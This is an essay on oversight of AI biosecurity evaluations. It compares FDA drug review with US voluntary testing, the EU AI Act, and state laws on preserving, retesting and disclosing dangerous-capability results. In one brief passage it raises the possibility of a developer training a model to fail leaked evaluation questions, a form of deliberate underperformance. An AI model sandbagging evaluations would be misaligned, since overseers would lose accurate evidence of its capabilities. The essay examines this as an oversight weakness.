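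Models that anyone can download are easier to preserve, because outsiders can keep a copy of the exact version tested. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, tested one such model with roughly 1,000 questions on bacterial threats and had 15 experts rate the answers. They withheld the model's name because it refused few of the questions and publicity could point an attacker to it. That is a sensible reason, but without the name outsiders can't confirm the ratings or find out whether a later version is safer. The team could have named the model to a government institute or another independent tester, which could then have repeated the test and published whether the results were similar.

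### When the model improves after the review

A good archive would help a checker decide whether a finding was right when the developer made it, but not whether it is still true. Suppose a confidential reviewer reads the whole record in March and correctly agrees that a model cannot do something dangerous. By September, the same model may be able to do it because users have found better ways of prompting it, or because someone has connected it to software that makes up for its weaknesses.

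Reed and colleagues note that benchmark scores depend on prompts, the software around a model, how many answers testers sample and how much computing time each answer gets. Testers therefore measure a lower limit on what a model can do, and that limit rises as people learn to use the model, even if the developer changes nothing. Mueller and Donoughe report that agents in SecureBio's tests could already use AI protein-design tools effectively, but applied their knowledge inconsistently over a computational task with several steps. A review that relied on that inconsistency would be out of date as soon as better software corrected it.

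The developer may also change the model itself, and SecureBio has already seen several models' refusal rates shift within months. Drug companies cannot change a product so quietly. When Purdue reformulated OxyContin to resist tampering, it had to submit the new tablet to the FDA, even though the active ingredient was the same.

A reviewer could deal with some of this by stating that its conclusion holds for a named version with a given set of tools, and that it expires after a fixed period or when the developer makes a substantial update. SecureBio's rules already commit it to disclosing which versions it tested. Outsiders could check an expiry date without seeing any of the evidence. Somebody would have to define a substantial update, though, and a developer would have an interest in a narrow definition.

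### Private questions and regular retesting

Someone could object to the comparison with Study 329 because nobody needs to re-examine a 2025 test of a model that almost nobody uses, and the useful question is how dangerous today's models are. On this view, an independent tester should keep a private set of questions and run every new model through it. Private questions are harder to cheat on, because a model may have learned the answers to published ones in training. Frequent retests would also catch changes that a single approval would miss.

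This view has considerable merit. Retesting a model on a benchmark is quick, whereas the Study 329 reanalysis appeared more than two years after the researchers first wrote to GSK. Some developers have already tested on a schedule. Google DeepMind once aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better methods, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Ho and Berg reported that the company's updated policy kept regular testing but no longer seemed to include those figures. They suggest that developers might also run slower, more realistic laboratory studies at fixed intervals, such as every six months. SecureBio planned to make its tests fast and routine in 2026.

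Retesting also protects against a test that is sometimes wrong. Suppose that a test misses a dangerous model 30% of the time. If four tests fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that all four miss it is

$$0.3^4 \approx 0.8\%$$

But if every test misses it because the testers use the same poor prompts, the chance stays at 30%. Regular retesting is therefore much less useful if the same team repeats the same method. Someone outside the team needs to see the method to notice the problem.

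Anthropic's report on Claude 4 described a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge but gave no example. Reed and colleagues point out that readers could not tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to reason and plan. They recommend publishing one question, with the name of the pathogen removed if necessary. A single question would show readers a good deal about the test without revealing much to future models.

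Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio licenses its evaluations to several AI developers, which lets them test models early and often. But this could also give developers the questions that outsiders will later use to judge their models. Even an honest company might let some questions leak into its training data, and a dishonest one could train its model to fail them. SecureBio could guard against this by holding back part of each question set and running that part itself.

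Old findings also matter more than the reply implies. People can keep using a downloadable model for as long as they want, because its developer cannot recall it. Past results are also the best evidence of whether to believe a developer's next claim. When Anthropic raised its February rating after the filter failure, people learned about its judgement as well as its models.

Testers can combine the two approaches. Before they drop an old test, they could run it and its replacement on the same models to check whether a jump in scores comes from the change of test. They could also deposit each result as they get it in an independent archive, along with the items in the table above.

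Retiring a test would also be a good time to publish more about it. Once a test is no longer in use, nobody needs to keep its questions out of training data, just as a drug company has less reason to guard its trial reports once generic copies arrive. Questions that are themselves dangerous would have to stay private, but the tester could publish the rest with the models' answers and grades so that outsiders could check the original verdicts.

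## Who can demand the full record

An archive of prompts, answers and grading rules would let someone check an old AI biosecurity finding, but only if the developer hands it over. Drug companies hand over their records because they cannot sell a drug until they do. In the United States, an AI developer can release a model without showing the federal government any biological test results. The European Union requires developers to report on these risks, but does not make them wait for approval.

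### What the FDA can require, inspect and refuse

The FDA can block a drug trial before it starts or stop it later with an order called a clinical hold. It can also reject an application to sell the drug if the studies are inadequate, the application contains a false statement about something important, or the company refused to let inspectors see its premises and records. Refusing a lawful inspection is also a federal offence.

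These powers work best on a company that still wants something from the FDA. The agency has no general power to subpoena documents, so a company that abandons a drug has less reason to answer its questions. Since 2007 the agency has been able to order certain safety studies of drugs already on sale. It can fine a company that keeps ignoring such an order up to $10 million in one proceeding, which is small next to the sales of a successful drug.

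Lying to the FDA carries heavier penalties. A false statement to a federal official can bring up to five years in prison, and the FDA can withdraw an approval won with false data and bar convicted people from the industry. In 2013 the American arm of Ranbaxy, an Indian generic drug maker, pleaded guilty to charges that included false statements to the FDA, and the company agreed to pay $500 million. GSK's 2012 settlement over paroxetine also covered its failure to give the FDA safety data on the diabetes drug Avandia.

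Both companies had misled the FDA for years, so a right to the full record did not guarantee that the agency got it. The agency learned of Ranbaxy's deception from a former employee. Inspectors visit few trial sites. In 2007, the inspector general of the FDA's parent department estimated that they had visited about 1% over the previous several years. But because the companies had a legal duty to report, prosecutors could charge them once the deception was discovered.

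An American AI developer is in a different position. The law against lying to federal officials would apply if the developer gave a government tester false results, but that law generally does not punish a company for leaving out something it had no duty to disclose.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed executive order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

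The order covers models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, with the help of a classified benchmark. The text does not mention biology, and it states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance. An official could not use this order to demand a developer's AI biosecurity findings.

A small centre in the Commerce Department tests models for biological risks under separate agreements with developers. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the centre early access to their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated older deals. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, and that its work covers biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking. Developers often supply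 models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

However, the centre has no permanent legal standing, and a developer can decline to take part. An Associated Press story, carried by Head Topics as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, found that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre receives $10 million a year, far less than 1% of the FDA's budget, although the FDA also oversees food, medical devices and much else.

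Under confidential review, the public cannot see the data but does learn the conclusion. If the centre publishes nothing, the public sees neither. The centre's testers may be doing excellent work, and a developer may fix a problem they find, but outsiders cannot tell whether the testers found a particular model dangerous.

In September six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a one-page accord with the White House. They promised internal controls that cover biosecurity and chemical threats, and an independent external auditor, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December they agreed to hire the auditor by the end of 2026 and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The accord is voluntary, and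 a company that hires its own auditor can choose how much to show the auditor.

### A framework that nobody can read

The White House confirmed in early August that the testing framework was final but gave no details, and by September it had still not released the text. Neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it in an interview.

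The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House to ask for publication. The group's Tim Harper told CBS News that the public has "a right to know what the government's interpretation of the law is". The Cato Institute argues that an evaluation is meant to give people a second opinion on a company's safety claims, which a secret one cannot do. It also asks whether a developer could still be liable for harm after making a false safety claim that the government had accepted. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favors large companies, which have read the rules, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview.

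Cato accepts that officials should withhold details that could help someone launch a cyberattack, but it wants them to publish the rest, such as the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging one. Drug regulation already works roughly this way. The FDA keeps much of a company's data confidential but publishes its rules and guidance on what a company must prove. Outsiders could criticise the Animal Rule before any smallpox drug had met it.

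Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued four federal offices on 1 September. It also asked for the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority for the reviews (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The first release came quickly, but officials had blacked out almost all of its 132 pages (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

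The administration gave a fuller answer on 30 October. It declined to produce the key documents despite its September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small website that covers AI disputes, summarises the government's letter and its list of withheld records.

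| Withheld record | Pages | Grounds the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; a cybersecurity information-sharing law; privileged government deliberations |
| A draft executive order from May, which discusses legal authority | 7 | Privileged government deliberations |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security; the same cybersecurity law; confidential commercial information |

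The government claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". A White House spokesperson had earlier given reporters a broader reason, saying that even if things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

National security is a plausible reason to hide parts of a document about testing models that can break into computers, but it is hard to believe that it justifies hiding all seven pages, including the definitions Cato asked for. The government also withheld the record on legal authority, so the public cannot learn the legal basis for the reviews, even though the government did not cite national security or claim that disclosure would be dangerous. The third group involves both security and commercial confidentiality because the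 government took the names from companies' confidential customer lists.

Unlike someone who doubts a redaction in a company's risk report, Protect Democracy can ask a judge to rule, and the judge may read the withheld pages in private. In early November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's grounds for withholding them, and the White House does not seem to have published the framework since.

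### What developers must give the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These duties have applied since August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on sale when the duties took effect.

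Companies can meet the duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its Safety and Security chapter sets out "state-of-the-art practices for managing systemic risks" (European Commission, 2025). A company that signs must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on sale. The report covers the risk assessment and the safeguards, and the company may not redact it unless national security law requires it. A company acting in good faith can send an interim version and complete it within 15 business days. The Code expects companies to keep their documentation for at least ten years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. A company that has not signed must show the Office that it meets the duties some other way.

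Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to enforce these rules. It can order a company to supply documents and information. If these are not enough, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the source code. It can require a company to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving incomplete or misleading answers. There seems to be no public case yet of the Office using these powers over a biological finding.

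Whether the fines are large enough depends on how often the Office would catch an omission. Suppose a company gains $G$ by leaving out a result, that the Office discovers this with probability $p$, and that it then takes away the gain and imposes a fine $F$. Leaving the result out does not pay if

$$pF > (1-p)G$$

If the Office catches one omission in ten, the fine must be more than nine times the gain to deter omissions. A fine of 3% of turnover would deter only omissions worth less than about 0.33% of turnover, or roughly €130 million for a company with sales of €40 billion. Avoiding a delay to an important model could easily be worth more. The threat of withdrawal adds to the deterrent, but the Office still has to discover that something is missing. The FDA has an easier task when a company leaves out an entire trial that the rules require, because it can refuse to approve the drug.

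The Act also requires the Office to keep what it learns confidential. This requirement protects trade secrets and other business information, as American drug law does, but it also protects public and national security. The Office could therefore withhold a dangerous test result that had no commercial value, which the FDA's disclosure rules do not clearly allow.

Outsiders can request the Office's documents under the same EU access-to-documents law that researchers used against the European Medicines Agency. That law requires officials to weigh the public interest in disclosure when they withhold a document to protect a company, but not when they withhold it to protect public security. Skipping that step makes sense when the hazard is real, but it would make a mistaken or convenient claim of hazard harder to overturn than a claim of commercial secrecy.

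### How much access is enough

The Code requires companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term in detail. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort the possible kinds of access into three levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, based on published evaluation reports, the wider literature and discussions with experts.

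| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Question it, including versions without safety training or filters | Also retrain it on the evaluator's data and see the probabilities behind its answers | Also examine and alter its internal workings |
| Information | The developer's assertions about its own tests; a list of safeguards and how well the filters work | Also a detailed account of test methods and settings | Also full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds and rules on employees' access |
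| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Matching standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

For Anthropic's February report, an evaluator at level 1 could have prompted Claude Opus 4.6 without its filters, but would have had to rely on Anthropic's word about the planning trial. At level 2, the evaluator would probably have learned how many people took part. Only level 3 includes the company's internal access rules, which might have led a reviewer to ask who could use a model without filters. Even then, the reviewer would have had to think of the contractors, whom Anthropic had overlooked.

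Charnock and colleagues consider level 1 the minimum for signatories under the Code, and think developers could provide level 2 now. They report that the access given has often fallen short. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. No outside evaluator appears to have had level 3 access to a model whose weights are private.

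An evaluator with deeper access, who can retrain a model or study its filters, learns things that would help an attacker and could leak them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage this risk by keeping the model on their own servers, logging what evaluators do and closing accounts automatically. They also acknowledge that people can read the Code differently, so a developer could dispute their access levels. The AI Office could settle this by publishing its own definition.

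Even 20 business days is short compared with a drug review. The FDA usually aims to finish a standard new-drug review about ten months after an initial check of the file. AI models change too quickly for a wait that long to make much sense, but four weeks is too short for a reviewer to get results from a laboratory trial like the eight-week one in Massachusetts, unless the developer started it well before the release.

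### The gaps GovAI found in European reporting

In October 2026 the research organisation GovAI identified three weaknesses in how providers report biological risk to the AI Office. Its *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* attributes them to the discretion that current rules give providers.

The Office has trouble comparing evaluations from different companies because their methods, baselines and formats differ. The 2025 reports on the virology test, for example, did not all include the same details. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting uplift. The Office could easily require this, and it would expose little dangerous information.

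Evaluations also focus on the public version of a model and cover other versions less consistently, such as those that approved customers can use with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's exemption for up to 10,000 employees of one life sciences company shows how large such a programme can be. GovAI wants providers to assess such programmes separately, which seems right because both the users and the safeguards differ.

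Finally, the Office sees little of how a company monitors, escalates and responds to worrying biological findings. Anthropic's filters missed contractors' conversations for 11 months, and the Act's duty to report serious incidents would probably not have covered this, because the Act defines such incidents mainly by harm that has occurred. Drug law is stricter about some defects. A manufacturer that learns it has shipped a contaminated batch must alert the FDA within three working days, even if nobody has become ill. GovAI recommends processes for reporting biological incidents after a model's release, and a similar rule would suit them well.

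Another priority among GovAI's nine recommendations is to tie each capability threshold to a named response, so that companies commit in advance to what they will do if they cross it. Some of the recommendations would need new guidance from the Office or changes to the Code. GovAI also has a stake in the system it criticises, because it belongs to a consortium that the Commission pays to develop tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as SecureBio announced when it joined the same consortium. The Office is at least getting its own tests, so it will not have to rely entirely on those the companies choose.

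The Act may also miss some of the relevant models. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, find its wording ambiguous on specialised biological models such as ESM3, which works with proteins. They think it desirable that the strictest duties apply. Otherwise, a regulator with strong powers over chatbots might have no right to see the biological tests of these models.

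### State laws

Some American states require more than the federal government does. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and to disclose how far outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Keeping it could prove useful, because a later investigator could ask for it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will also require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a yearly audit by an outside firm and let the attorney general read the unredacted report, but the governor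 vetoed it in 2024.

### Which regime comes closest to drug review

The EU's system is the closest. The table compares it with the FDA and the US federal arrangement for AI.

| | FDA, new drugs | US federal government, AI | EU, AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company supply test results? | Yes, before sale | No | Yes, by the time of sale for signatories to the Code |
| Can the regulator check them? | Yes, including at trial sites | Only as far as the developer agrees | Yes, through documents and its own tests |
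| Can it block release? | Yes | The June order creates no such power | It can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Are its standards public? | Yes | The framework is secret | Yes, though often vague |

The EU still lacks the FDA's most effective power, which is to keep a drug off the market until the company has persuaded the agency to approve it. The AI Office acts only after someone notices a problem with a model. A European developer can file a weak biological assessment, release the model and argue with the Office afterwards. By then, many people may be using the model, and the Office may be reluctant to withdraw it.

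A power to demand records also works poorly without a power to demand tests. A developer that must hand over every result has a reason to avoid trials that might go badly. Drug companies must run trials to win approval. The AI Act requires evaluations, and the Code sets standards for them, but providers still have a lot of freedom in choosing methods. Anthropic did not run its planning trial on Opus 4.6, so no regulator could have demanded the result. The Office could fix this by specifying when a model needs an uplift trial and how large the trial must be.

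The power to demand the full record would do less to address the other differences between drugs and AI. An official who can read everything still has to decide what the public may see, and the White House framework shows that an official can withhold even the standards. The EU's confidentiality rule is better suited to dangerous information than the FDA's, but it sets no date for reconsidering a decision to withhold.

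A regulator cannot demand data on outcomes that have not happened. SIGA gave the FDA all the data it required on tecovirimat, but the agency could not learn whether the drug saves people with smallpox. A regulator with access to AI developers' logs could count attempts at misuse across several companies, which no single company can do. This would catch some users who switch developers after a refusal, but not those who run a downloaded model privately.

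The power to compel developers would help most with tests that go out of date. A regulator could require developers to keep transcripts, old model versions and the settings for each test, and to retest after a major update. The Code already asks signatories to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, which suits AI better than a single approval. The AI Office could add a short list of the records a later checker would need and ask for them with the first report.
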